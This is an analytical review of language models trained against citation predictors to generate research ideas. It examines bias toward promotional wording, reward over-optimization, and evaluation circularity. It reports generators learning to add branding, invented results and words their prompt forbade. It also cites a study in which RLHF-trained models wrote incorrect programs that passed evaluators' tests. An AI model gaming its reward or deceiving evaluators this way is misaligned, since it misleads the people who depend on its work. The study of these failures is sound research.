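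Among the individually scored articles in clinical medicine, reading grade level had a rank correlation of 0.329 with ChatGPT's ratings and 0.124 with the expert's. In public health, the correlations were 0.218 and 0.037. Across all 34 subject areas, harder language was associated with significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 and significantly lower scores in one. Its association with departmental scores was positive in nine areas and negative in six.

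Abstract length was less consistently related to scores. Longer abstracts went with higher ChatGPT scores in 22 subject areas and lower ones in seven, including clinical medicine, where journals often limit abstract length. Departmental scores were significantly related to length in 15 areas, and in 12 of those, shorter abstracts went with higher scores.

Part of the difference between ChatGPT and the experts could be a statistical artefact. Let $f$ be a feature of the abstract, $y$ the expert's score and $\hat y$ the best possible estimate of $y$ from the abstract. Then

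$$\operatorname{corr}(f,\hat y) = \frac{\operatorname{corr}(f,y)}{\operatorname{corr}(\hat y,y)}.$$

The estimate leaves out everything about $y$ that can't be predicted from the abstract, so every feature of the abstract correlates more strongly with the estimate than with the real score. Suppose ChatGPT's ratings were the best possible and had a correlation of 0.4 with the expert's. In clinical medicine, where the expert's figure is 0.124, we would expect about 0.124/0.4 = 0.31 for ChatGPT, close to the actual 0.329. (This formula is only approximate for rank correlations.) In public health we would expect 0.09, but the actual figure is more than twice that.

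In several biomedical and technical subjects, Kousha and Thelwall found that harder language correlated with higher ChatGPT scores, but its correlation with actual citations was weaker and usually negative. ChatGPT's ratings in those fields therefore don't simply reproduce the link between style and citations. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that a language model may have been trained on many weak, badly written manuscripts and learned to associate plain language with poor research. They also stress that correlations can't show that complex wording itself raises a score. For example, an abstract about an advanced statistical method has long words because of its content.

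These findings may not carry over to a citation predictor, because training on citations should change the original model's preferences. A builder can check by comparing slopes instead of correlations. If actual log citations rise by 0.04 for each standard deviation of grade level, a well-calibrated model's predictions should also rise by about 0.04, however noisy citations are. A slope of 0.10 would mean that the predictor overstates how much citations rise with complex language. Equal slopes would mean that it matches citations in this respect, but it could still be rewarding the wrong thing if experts' quality scores don't rise with complexity.

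### What published edits have shown

Scoring an abstract before and after an edit shows the effect of that edit without the other differences that exist between two papers. *LLM4Impact* reports such a test on 20 computer science papers with two versions of its model, giving the results as changes in the predicted five-year citation count.

| Edit to the abstract | 0.6B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
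| Shuffle the sentences | +15.7 | −1.3 |
| Keep only the first sentence | −118.6 | −48.3 |
| Replace it with a generic template | −105.6 | −58.5 |
| Replace it with another paper's abstract | −94.3 | −35.4 |

Shuffling the abstract's sentences changed the predictions little, especially for the larger model, while removing or replacing the content lowered them sharply. The system also receives the citation graph and publication date, but its language-model component showed almost the same changes by itself. For the 7B model, the generic template lowered that component's prediction by 59.0. Both models use the abstract's content, as *LLM4Impact* concludes.

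None of these edits isolates the effect of promotional wording. Shuffling keeps every word, so a predictor that only counted promotional words would give the same score. The other edits change content and wording together. Cutting an abstract to its first sentence removes its results, most of its length and probably most of its promotional words, and the table doesn't show which loss affected the score. Replacing an abstract with another paper's changes the topic and style, and creates a mismatch with the title and references.

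A non-exhaustive search found no study that changes only a text's promotional wording and then rescores it with a citation predictor. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* has suitable texts, which describe the same methods and results in different wording, but it relates rhetorical strength to real citations rather than to a predictor's scores. Peng and colleagues' edited grant proposals would also be suitable, but the team scored them only with a sentiment model.

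*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) uses a helpful design for a related problem, testing AI reviewers. It gives them some papers edited to damage the logic, such as by making a conclusion disagree with the results, and others with only surface changes, such as added spelling mistakes. Comparing a model's responses to both kinds of edit shows whether a small response to one kind is small for that model.

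### A worked edit test

To test whether a regression predictor rewards promotional language, a builder could start with 200 recent abstracts. Recent abstracts are better because editing an older one could change its score just by making a memorized text harder to recognize.

For each abstract, the builder prepares several versions. A shortened example might look like this:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
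| Plain | We describe a method for counting seals in aerial photographs. On 600 test images, its counts are fairly close to those of human observers, with an average error of 6%. This result is relevant to conservation. |
| Promotional | We unveil a method for counting seals in aerial photographs. On 600 test images, its counts are remarkably close to those of human observers, with an average error of 6%. This breakthrough is vital to conservation. |
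| Longer | The plain version, plus: "The photographs show seals from above, and the method reports how many seals each photograph contains." |
| Keyword | The plain version, plus: "We also discuss implications for foundation models." |
| Keyword control | The plain version, plus: "We also discuss implications for future work." |
| Weaker result | The plain version, with an average error of 60% instead of 6%. |

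The plain and promotional versions have the same number of words, so length can't explain a difference between them. The promotional version leaves out "first" and "state-of-the-art" because they would add factual claims. The longer version adds a sentence that repeats what a reader already knows. The keyword sentence must be true of the paper, though a brief remark in the discussion section is enough to support it, and its control sentence has the same length and structure. The version with the weaker result changes the substance but almost none of the wording.

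A language model can write 200 such sets faster than a person can, but it can also change more than the wording. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) lists common problems in machine-rewritten abstracts, including missing numbers and method names and added procedures. If a rewrite drops "on 600 test images", the two versions no longer differ only in wording, so someone should check every pair for differences in content before scoring it. If a language model writes the promotional versions, it should write the plain ones too. Otherwise the comparison will mix the effect of promotion with the effect of machine-written style.

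A neutral paraphrase is another good control because it shows how much the score moves when the wording changes for no particular purpose. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), a study of which papers language models choose to cite, requires such paraphrases to share almost no five-word sequences with the original, preserve its content, and stay within 15% of its length.

The builder now scores every version. For abstract $i$, let

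$$d_i = \hat y_i^{\text{promotional}} - \hat y_i^{\text{plain}},$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted value of $\ln(1+x)$ and $x$ is the number of citations. Suppose the 200 differences have a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.40. (All results in this example are invented.) The 95% confidence interval for the mean is

$$0.12 \pm 1.96\times\frac{0.40}{\sqrt{200}} = 0.12 \pm 0.055,$$

or about 0.06 to 0.18. Taking exponentials turns this into a ratio. On average, the promotional version gets about 13% more predicted citations, with an interval of 7% to 19%. (Strictly, the percentages apply to one plus the count, which makes little difference unless the count is small.)

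The other comparisons work the same way:

| Comparison | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Change in predicted citations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional vs plain | 0.12 | 0.40 | +7% to +19% |
| Neutral paraphrase vs plain | 0.01 | 0.35 | −4% to +6% |
| Longer vs plain | 0.03 | 0.30 | −1% to +7% |
| Keyword vs keyword control | 0.20 | 0.50 | +14% to +31% |
| Weaker result vs plain | −0.05 | 0.35 | −9% to 0% |

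Given these results, the builder should worry most about keywords, because one sentence about foundation models raises the prediction by more than all the promotional edits together. The test shows no clear reward for length, but an effect of up to 7% remains possible. The worst result is in the last row, where making the error ten times larger lowers the prediction by less than promotional wording raises it. This row also helps explain why the test needs a change in substance, since without it a 13% increase might look tolerable.

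An average can hide large differences between abstracts. If the differences are normally distributed, the promotional version scores higher for about 62% of abstracts and lower for the rest. Much of this spread may come from the predictor's sensitivity to any rewording, since even neutral paraphrases change scores with a standard deviation of 0.35. A builder should look at the largest individual gains, because they may come from particular phrases.

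The number of abstracts limits how small an effect the test can detect. With 200 abstracts and a standard deviation of 0.40, the interval extends 0.055 on either side of the mean, so the test would probably miss an effect of 0.03. With 1,000 abstracts, it extends 0.025. Writing five promotional versions of each abstract helps less than using five times as many abstracts, because scores for versions of the same abstract tend to be similar. A builder who uses several versions should average their scores for each abstract before computing the interval.

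A pairwise judge such as Tong and colleagues' compares two texts, so its response to promotional wording can be tested by comparing the plain and promotional versions of each abstract with the same ten rival papers, in both orders, and measuring how the share of wins changes. With 200 abstracts, this takes 4,000 comparisons per version. Comparing the two versions with each other would be a strange test, because the judge would never have seen two abstracts of the same paper in training. The rivals should include papers about as strong as the original, because wording is unlikely to change the result when one paper is much stronger.

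The 13% is an effect on the predictor's score, not on real citations. Both versions describe the same research, so a predictor meant to measure the research should give them nearly the same score.

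## Training an idea generator on predicted citations

Scientific Thinker, the idea generator Tong and colleagues presented in March 2026, reads the title and abstract of an existing paper and proposes a follow-up. The generator Kale and colleagues described in September starts from a stated research goal instead. The two groups also turn the citation predictor's output into a reward differently.

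### Eight proposals in a round robin

Scientific Thinker trains on 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025. For each of these seed papers, the model is prompted to propose a follow-up idea with "high academic value and potential impact". It writes out its reasoning, then a title and a moderate-length abstract in the style of an ordinary academic paper. The prompt allows it to apply the seed paper's method to another field or introduce an entirely new problem, so a proposal may score well just because it has moved to a more active research topic.

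The generator writes eight proposals for each seed. Scientific Judge compares every proposal with the other seven, which takes 28 comparisons. In each comparison, the judge receives the titles and abstracts, but not the reasoning behind them, and picks which of the two "papers" has more citations. Tong and colleagues chose comparisons because no objective scale exists for scoring a single idea. This adds computing time, since one pass through the seeds takes 112,000 comparisons for 32,000 proposals. The judge used here has 4 billion parameters, even when the generator has 30 billion. It scores 77.3% on the main test of published papers, about five points less than the 30-billion-parameter version.

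A proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If proposal $i$ wins $w_i$ of its seven, then

$$r_i = \frac{w_i}{7},$$

so five wins give a reward of 0.71. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose the judge's verdicts put the eight proposals in a clear order, with no ties. The best wins seven comparisons, the next wins six, and so on down to zero. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.327, so the proposal with five wins gets an advantage of

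$$\hat A = \frac{0.714 - 0.5}{0.327} \approx 0.65.$$

| Wins | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | +1.53 |
| 6 | 0.86 | +1.09 |
| 5 | 0.71 | +0.65 |
| 4 | 0.57 | +0.22 |
| 3 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 0.29 | −0.65 |
| 1 | 0.14 | −1.09 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −1.53 |

The update applies to the whole response, so it also reinforces the reasoning that led to a winning abstract.

### Why the average reward stays at 0.5

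Every comparison has one winner, so the eight proposals always share 28 wins, however good or bad they are:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{w_i}{7} = \frac{28}{56} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Similarly, the average player in a round-robin chess tournament scores half the available points, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters.

Builders usually watch the average reward to see whether training is working. Here the average stays at 0.5 whether the ideas get better, worse or only wordier. To detect a change, builders need to compare new ideas against a fixed set, such as proposals saved from the untrained generator. The win rate against that set can rise, although it still only measures what the judge prefers.

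The round robin also produces a training signal from every seed, even if the proposals are equally good. Eight proposals with seven comparisons each can't all win exactly half, so their rewards always differ. In the closest possible result, four proposals win four comparisons and four win three. Their rewards are 0.57 and 0.43, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this small difference into advantages of +1 and −1. Eight proposals with the same substance therefore change the generator about as much as eight very different ones.

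If the judge chooses at random between equally good proposals, these pushes roughly cancel out over thousands of seeds, but the effect of a consistent preference does not. Suppose all eight proposals are equally good, four give their method a catchy name, and the judge picks a named proposal over an unnamed one 55% of the time. The named proposals win 3.7 comparisons on average and the others 3.3, which gives average advantages of about +0.15 and −0.15. This difference is small compared with the random variation in any one group, but it favors named proposals in every group, so a generator can learn from it.

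Training goes through the seeds only once, which limits how far the generator can follow such a preference. The penalty for drifting from the original model is a weaker safeguard, because Tong and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.03 when they trained the judge.

### Four ideas and five citation levels

Kale and colleagues use a reward model that scores each idea separately. They split about 100,000 computer science papers in half, with one half for the reward model and the other for the generator, so that the reward model wouldn't score ideas for goals it had memorized. This is a sensible precaution against one kind of reward hacking, but any preference the reward model learned for certain wording would carry over to the generator's half.

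The reward model is Qwen3-8B with an output layer designed for ordered categories. It answers four yes-or-no questions in sequence: whether the idea belongs above the lowest of the five citation levels, whether it belongs above the second if it is above the first, and so on. Suppose it gives these answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Multiplying them step by step gives 0.9, 0.72, 0.43 and 0.13 for the chance of exceeding each level. Two of these are above one half, so the predicted level is $\hat y = 2$, counting from zero, which is "Medium". The reward is

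$$r = \frac{\hat y}{4}\times 5,$$

or 2.5 in this case. The only possible rewards are 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5.

On held-out papers, the reward model predicts the right citation level 48.0% of the time and comes within one level 90.6% of the time. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time, and GPT-5 without training on the task reached 27.7%. But some of the reward model's accuracy may come from the goals, which won't help it compare the generator's ideas for a single goal. Kale and colleagues also trained simple word-count models, the best of which reached 34.5% accuracy from the goal alone and 36.2% from the goal and idea together. So, at least for a simple model, adding the idea improves predictions only slightly. Testing the 8B model on goals alone would help show whether the idea adds equally little to its accuracy.

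Supervised training first teaches the generator, another copy of Qwen3-8B, to reproduce a published paper's idea from its goal. The papers are spread about evenly over the five citation levels, so the generator learns what an idea description looks like without favouring the highly cited ones.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the prompt contains a goal and instructions to write a paragraph of 8 to 12 sentences explaining how the method works from input to output, without words such as "novel" and "state-of-the-art". The generator writes four ideas per goal, and the reward model scores each one. If three are "Medium" and one is "High", the rewards are 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 3.75. The mean is 2.81 and the standard deviation is 0.54, so the "High" idea gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If the fourth idea were "Very High" instead, its advantage would still be +1.73, because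 dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. For the same reason, the advantages would not change if the scale ran to 1 or 100 instead of 5.

If all four ideas fall in the same level, the generator gets no signal about which is better. Even with such coarse levels, small bonuses for wording still matter. A catchy name does nothing for an idea in the middle of a level, but it can raise an idea near a boundary by a whole level. Over thousands of ideas, these rare large gains add up to about as much as a small gain for every idea would.

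The average reward can rise in this system, and a rise from 2.5 to 3.75 means the average prediction has moved up by one level, such as from "Medium" to "High". A builder can see that training is having an effect, but over-optimization would also raise the average.

During reinforcement learning, Kale and colleagues limited each idea to 256 tokens. The descriptions in their data are mostly around 200 words long, which in technical English usually takes more than 256 tokens. The reward model therefore probably scored many incomplete ideas, which may have unintentionally trained the generator to put its highest-scoring material early. They raised the limit to 500 tokens for the final evaluation.

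### Scientific Thinker's results

Tong and colleagues tested Scientific Thinker on 200 new seed papers from the training months and 200 from August to December 2025. For each seed, the trained and untrained versions of the generator each proposed one idea. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then voted on which idea would get more citations. The table shows how often the trained version won.

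| Generator | Reward model | January–July seeds | August–December seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | Scientific Judge (4B) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| 30B | Same 4B model without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| 4B | Scientific Judge (4B) | 76.5% | 76.0% |

In the middle row, the reward model is an ordinary chat model with no training on citation labels. The generator trained with it still beat the untrained version in 73.0% of cases, whereas an unchanged generator would win about half the time. So 23 of the 31.5 points that the full method gained on the January–July seeds did not require training on citations.

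The chat model may already have been able to predict citations fairly well. It picks the more cited paper in both orders for 58.1% of the pairs in the main test, where random guessing would score 25%. Alternatively, language models may prefer similar abstracts, so that training on one model's preferences also produces abstracts that other models prefer. Citation training does seem to add some benefit. With 200 seeds, each percentage has a margin of error of five or six points, so the 8.5-point difference on the earlier seeds could be partly luck, but the 12.5-point difference on the later ones is harder to attribute to luck.

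Tong and colleagues also compared the 30B generator with the three voting models, which wrote ideas for the same seeds. On the January–July seeds, its win rate rose from 37.5% to 61.0% against GPT-5.2, from 33.0% to 58.5% against GLM-5, and from 20.5% to 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. In each contest, the opposing model was also on the voting panel. If language models favour their own writing, this would have hurt Scientific Thinker, so such a bias can't explain the gains. A more serious imbalance is that Scientific Thinker had been trained to win this kind of vote, whereas its opponents had not.

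### Kale's results

Kale and colleagues used three OpenAI models to compare each generated idea with the idea from the published paper that supplied the goal. A generated idea counted as "impactful" if its expected scientific contribution was comparable to or greater than that of the published idea. The criteria include relevance, specificity, novelty, soundness and feasibility, and the models were instructed to answer no when in doubt. The evaluation covered 7,472 goals.

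| Evaluator | Untrained | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Increase in odds, untrained to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% | ×4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% | ×2.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% | ×7.0 |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% | ×2.4 |

The last column compares the odds, meaning the number of impactful ideas divided by the number of non-impactful ones. This puts strict and lenient evaluators on a more comparable scale. GPT-5.1 rated the fewest ideas as impactful, but its ratings showed the largest relative improvement.

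All three evaluators prefer the final generator, and with this many goals the improvement can't be chance. The absolute figures mean much less, because they depend on the evaluators' standards as much as on the ideas. GPT-4.1 rates 82% of the ideas in one set as impactful, while GPT-5.1 rates only 20% of the same set that way, so "51.66% impactful" is not a measure of the ideas alone.

The majority vote adds little to this, because GPT-4.1 votes yes so often and GPT-5.1 so rarely that GPT-4o's vote usually determines the outcome. The bottom row is within about two points of GPT-4o's. The apparent harm from supervised training also reflects only GPT-4o's ratings, since the other two evaluators rated the generator slightly higher after that stage.

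Kale and colleagues report a citation-weighted score too, which gives more credit for matching a highly cited reference. By their formula, an impactful idea earns $y + 1$ points, where $y$ is the reference's citation level from 0 to 4, and the score is the average over all goals. The published value for the final generator, 0.763 by majority vote, doesn't fit this formula. The test set has 1,549 references in the lowest level and 1,552 in the next. Even if the generator's 3,860 successes included all of those, the other 759 would earn at least three points each, and the score would be at least

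$$\frac{1549\times 1 + 1552\times 2 + 759\times 3}{7472} \approx 0.93.$$

Perhaps the calculation left out the added 1. The unweighted percentages don't depend on it, so they are the safer ones to use.

### The same question twice

During training, Scientific Judge predicted which of two ideas would receive more citations. In the evaluation, Tong and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro an identical prompt. The evaluation therefore tests whether these models also predict more citations for the trained generator's ideas.

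Tong and colleagues' use of several independent evaluators helps guard against a generator that exploits quirks of its own reward model. If a particular 4B judge gives high scores to an odd phrase, the generator can fill its ideas with that phrase, but three larger models from other companies would probably not rate those ideas highly. The evaluators are independent only in the sense that different companies built them, though. All of them learned from much the same scientific literature, in which more promotional abstracts tend to have more citations. If all three overrate confident abstracts with a named framework, a vote among them won't correct the error.

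Even evaluators that predicted citations perfectly might prefer an idea for its wording. In one published example, the summarized reasons for Gemini 3 Pro's verdict include that the winning idea is "better-branded". Branding is a reasonable basis for predicting citations, though a poor one for judging whether an idea is good science. Most of the other reasons in the three published examples concern ease of adoption, breadth of use and fit with current trends, which are also reasonable grounds for predicting citations.

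Tong and colleagues defend the panel by pointing to its record on published papers, where the majority vote picked the more cited paper 84.4% of the time. Their project page lists scores of 72.7% to 75.7% for the individual models, but those count a model as correct only if it picks the right paper in both orders of presentation, so the difference doesn't show how much voting helps. The published pairs had wide citation gaps, whereas each evaluation pair consists of two ideas that two versions of one model generated from the same seed. Nobody knows how accurate the panel is on the evaluation pairs, because the ideas have no citations.

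The high win rate is itself a clue. Let $p$ be the share of seeds for which the trained generator's idea really would be cited more, and $a$ the panel's accuracy. If the panel's errors don't favour either generator, the trained one will win a share

$$w = ap + (1-a)(1-p)$$

of the votes. For a panel that does better than chance, this can't exceed $a$, even if the trained generator's idea is better every time. A win rate of 81.5% therefore requires an accuracy of at least 81.5%, nearly as high as on published papers with wide citation gaps. Either the trained generator's ideas would attract far more citations than the untrained one's, making the choice easy, or the panel's errors lean towards the trained generator. A shared liking for certain wording would produce the second pattern. (With only 200 seeds the true win rate could be a few points lower, but the argument would be much the same.)

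Scientific Thinker won 83.0% of the votes on seed papers from August to December 2025, which are later than the training seeds, so it had not just learned good follow-ups to particular papers. But the same panel answered the same question about the earlier and later seeds, so a bias in the panel would inflate both results.

### Historical ideas as a reference

The evaluation by Kale and colleagues is less circular. Their reward model predicts a citation level, while their evaluators judge scientific contribution against a list of criteria. The evaluators also get a published idea as a reference, a more concrete standard than their own sense of what sounds important.

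The evaluator is still comparing two descriptions and can't check whether the generated method would work. One of its criteria is specificity, under which it should reject ideas that are vague or lack a clear mechanism. Kale and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning made the generator's ideas more detailed, with clearer modules and constraints. Extra detail can make an idea more useful, but a language model can also add plausible components to a mediocre idea, and an evaluator reading one paragraph may not be able to tell which has happened.

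The evaluator also receives the reference's citation level, and its instructions require a higher standard when that level is high, so it may reject an idea partly because the reference was highly cited. This doesn't favour any version of the generator, since all are compared with the same reference and label. But it makes the absolute percentages harder to interpret and brings citations back into an evaluation meant to reduce dependence on them.

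Neither evaluation used human judges, and neither group carried out any of the ideas. Many of the abstracts in the Scientific Thinker test report successful experiments anyway, because the prompt asks for something that looks like an academic abstract. The voting models were asked to compare two "papers" and had no way to discount invented results. The untrained generator also invents results, so the trained one gains an advantage from this only if it has learned to invent more attractive ones.

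Both groups acknowledge much of this. Tong and colleagues write that their evaluation may not fully reflect the ideas' potential impact because nobody has tested them experimentally. They suggest implementing some in future work. Kale and colleagues say that their evaluators may have stylistic biases and call the evaluation "only an approximation of real scientific usefulness". They also warn that people could use such generators to produce ideas "optimized for attention" instead of scientific value.

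Tong and colleagues are less cautious in their headline claims. They conclude that Scientific Thinker "proposes scientific ideas with higher potential impact", defining potential impact as the citations a paper can be expected to collect. But they measured how often three language models predicted more citations for one abstract than for another.

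## Telling better ideas from more persuasive wording

A predictor can be reliable on published papers and still mostly reward wording when it scores a model's ideas. Published papers differ greatly in substance, but proposals that one model writes for the same prompt may differ much less. If the proposals vary in wording as much as papers do, more of the comparisons between them will depend on wording.

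### Picking the best of sixteen

Suppose a predictor's score is

$$\text{score} = S + W,$$

where $S$ depends on the substance of a text and $W$ on its wording. Assume that the two are independent and normally distributed. The standard deviations in the first two rows of the table are invented, and the other rows follow from them.

| | Published papers | Proposals for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of $S$ | 1.0 | 0.3 |
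| Standard deviation of $W$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wording's share of the variance | 26% | 80% |
| Chance that the higher-scoring of two texts has the better substance | 83% | 65% |
| Average gain in score from picking the best of 16 | 2.06 | 1.18 |
| Part of that gain due to substance | 1.51 | 0.24 |

Both columns use the same predictor, which gives the same bonus for the same wording. When it picks the best of 16 proposals, four fifths of the gain in score comes from wording, even though someone testing it on published papers would conclude that it judges research well. Someone who could judge substance alone would have gained 0.53 in substance from the same 16 proposals, more than twice what the predictor gained.

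The gain divides in proportion to the variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive this rule for a reward that equals the true quality plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed:

$$\text{expected gain in } S = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_W^2} \times \text{gain in score}.$$

Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator instead of selecting one of its outputs, but in the experiments the relation between reward and true quality looked similar for both methods.

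The result depends heavily on how much the wording varies, and one model's proposals may sound alike. If the standard deviation of $W$ were 0.2 instead of 0.6, wording would make up only 31% of the variance. A builder can estimate wording's actual share by rewriting all the proposals for a prompt in the same neutral style and measuring how much of the variation in score remains.

The assumption that $S$ and $W$ are independent is also doubtful. Researchers may write more confidently about better ideas, which would make the correlation positive, or vague ideas may make grand claims easier, which would make it negative. With a correlation of +0.5, picking the highest-scoring of 16 would improve substance by 0.40. With −0.5 it would not improve substance, and with −0.7 it would reduce substance by 0.14 even as the score rose.

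The normal distribution rules out very large bonuses for rare phrases. Suppose that one proposal in 500 contains a phrase that raises its score by five points. Someone picking from 16 proposals would seldom see the phrase, but Tong and colleagues' training run produces 32,000 proposals, so it would appear about 64 times. Proposals containing it would win nearly every time, whatever their ideas, and training would make the phrase more common.

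### Reading the published samples

Tong and colleagues print three pairs of proposals, each pair written for one seed paper before and after training. For each of five research goals, Kale and colleagues print ideas from the untrained generator, the generator after supervised training, and the final generator. The table compares the untrained and final versions, with lengths rounded to the nearest five words. Promotional words include "novel", "crucially", "robust" and "truly" where they describe the work itself, though another reader might count a few differently.

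| Subject | Words | Coined names | Promotional words | Claims of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong: exploration in reinforcement learning | 195 → 210 | distributional priming → UG-VR | 6 → 9 | yes → yes |
| Tong: financial reasoning | 190 → 215 | UA-FR → MarketFlow | 4 → 5 | yes → yes |
| Tong: reasoning with tools | 125 → 165 | CoRAG → MetaAgent, DA-RL | 4 → 6 | yes → yes |
| Kale: detecting faked faces | 250 → 230 | none → MAViT and five named parts | 1 → 4 | no → yes |
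| Kale: classifying images from few examples | 255 → 195 | none → none | 1 → 2 | no → no |
| Kale: emergency messages | 235 → 200 | none → EMERGENCY | 0 → 1 | no → no |
| Kale: pavement cracks | 120 → 145 | none → Dilated-DBCRNet | 0 → 0 | no → no |
| Kale: charging mixed power sources | 155 → 145 | none → none | 0 → 0 | no → no |

All three of Scientific Thinker's proposals became longer and more promotional after training. Promotional words rose from about 2.7 to 3.4 per hundred, so the increase isn't only due to length. Both the trained and untrained versions contain invented results, though none of the six abstracts includes a numerical one.

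In Kale's samples, four of the five ideas became shorter. The clearest warning sign is still the invented state-of-the-art result in the idea for detecting faked faces. The prompt had forbidden any discussion of evaluation and the words "novel", "state-of-the-art" and "superior", but all three words appear in the final version. The citation reward can't explain all the coined names, because two ideas already had them (SSL4Few and ER-Mind) after supervised training alone, which taught the generator to imitate descriptions of published work.

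Kale and colleagues read their samples more favourably, as evidence that training made the ideas more concrete. The charging idea supports this reading. The version from before training describes a general feedback loop, while the final one specifies that switches connect capacitors in parallel when voltage differences pass a threshold, and that the system then charges the sources in sequence.

Elsewhere the extra detail is less convincing. The final idea for emergency messages includes a training objective that penalizes "hallucinated data", meaning information the language model has made up, but it doesn't explain how the system would recognize such data, which is the difficult part of the problem. Kale and colleagues' commentary still lists the objective among the idea's strengths.

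Scientific Thinker's winning proposal on tools contradicts itself. It promises "zero-shot generalization to unseen tools", meaning generalization without examples, but then adds that this takes a few demonstration examples. The proposal on exploration reports answers that are less varied overall than those from standard training, but correct answers that are more varied. This is possible if the wrong answers become much less varied, but it needs explaining. All three voting models preferred both proposals to the untrained model's versions, and neither problem appears in the published summaries of their reasons.

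But training also changed the substance of the ideas. In the exploration example, the untrained generator proposed altering the model before reinforcement learning begins, while the trained one proposed adding a bonus to the reward. GLM-5, one of the voting models, favoured the trained generator's idea partly because researchers could adopt it more easily, a reason that doesn't depend on wording. In the financial example, the subject changed from incomplete documents to live markets, which Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-5 linked to current trends.

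Eight examples prove very little about either generator. Even if training had no effect on length, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three of Scientific Thinker's proposals became longer. The examples also show only successes. The voting models unanimously preferred the trained version in each of Tong's three pairs, and Kale and colleagues' commentary favours the final version every time. In Kale's full test, GPT-4o judged only the untrained generator's idea impactful for 397 goals, and only the final generator's idea impactful for 1,206. A published sample of those 397 would have been useful. Both groups could also use a short program to count words, coined names and claimed results across all their outputs.

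### Experiments on over-optimization

Over-optimization is expensive to study with human judges because they would have to rate answers at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers it had labelled, then optimized language models against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the "true" score, given by the large model, rose at first and then fell.

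For picking the best of $n$ answers, the true gain followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model typically writes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance. For example, if true quality peaked when choosing among 19 answers, it would return to its starting level when choosing among about 8,000.

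A simple sum of independent, normally distributed parts can't produce such a fall, because it always yields some improvement in substance. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise violates those assumptions or some other kind of failure causes the fall.

They also found that a larger generator gained less from training, but its true score peaked after about the same amount of optimization. This is mildly reassuring about Tong and colleagues' use of a small judge to train a much larger generator, though these experiments used GPT-3 models and ordinary instructions rather than research ideas.

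More training data helps, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their theory and experiments suggest that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the amount by which training may change the generator's outputs, on the scale of $d^2$. If $M$ is the limiting factor, going from Tong's 720,341 pairs to ten times as many would raise the ceiling by only about 8%.

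In these experiments the true judge supplied the labels, so more labels brought the reward model closer to what the researchers wanted. A predictor that learned citation labels perfectly, however, would still reward any wording that attracts citations. Someone building an idea generator also lacks a true judge to show when quality begins to fall.

Training on people's approval has a similar problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which no one deliberately designed the reward to be exploited. On a programming task, the models learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed all the evaluators' tests. The programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for. Evaluators of research proposals are in an even weaker position because they have nothing to run.

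### Carrying out the ideas

The most direct check is to do the research. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Participants chose preferred topics and then received an idea at random, without knowing its source. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

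Experts had rated the same ideas on paper in an earlier study. The table gives the average ratings out of ten before and after the work.

| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

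Before the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas had significantly higher ratings than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards the AI ideas had lower ratings, but the differences were not significant when each idea's ratings were averaged into one. The firmer result is that ratings fell significantly more for AI ideas than for human ideas on every measure. Reviewers may judge finished papers by different standards from proposals, but that applied to both groups. Ratings before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

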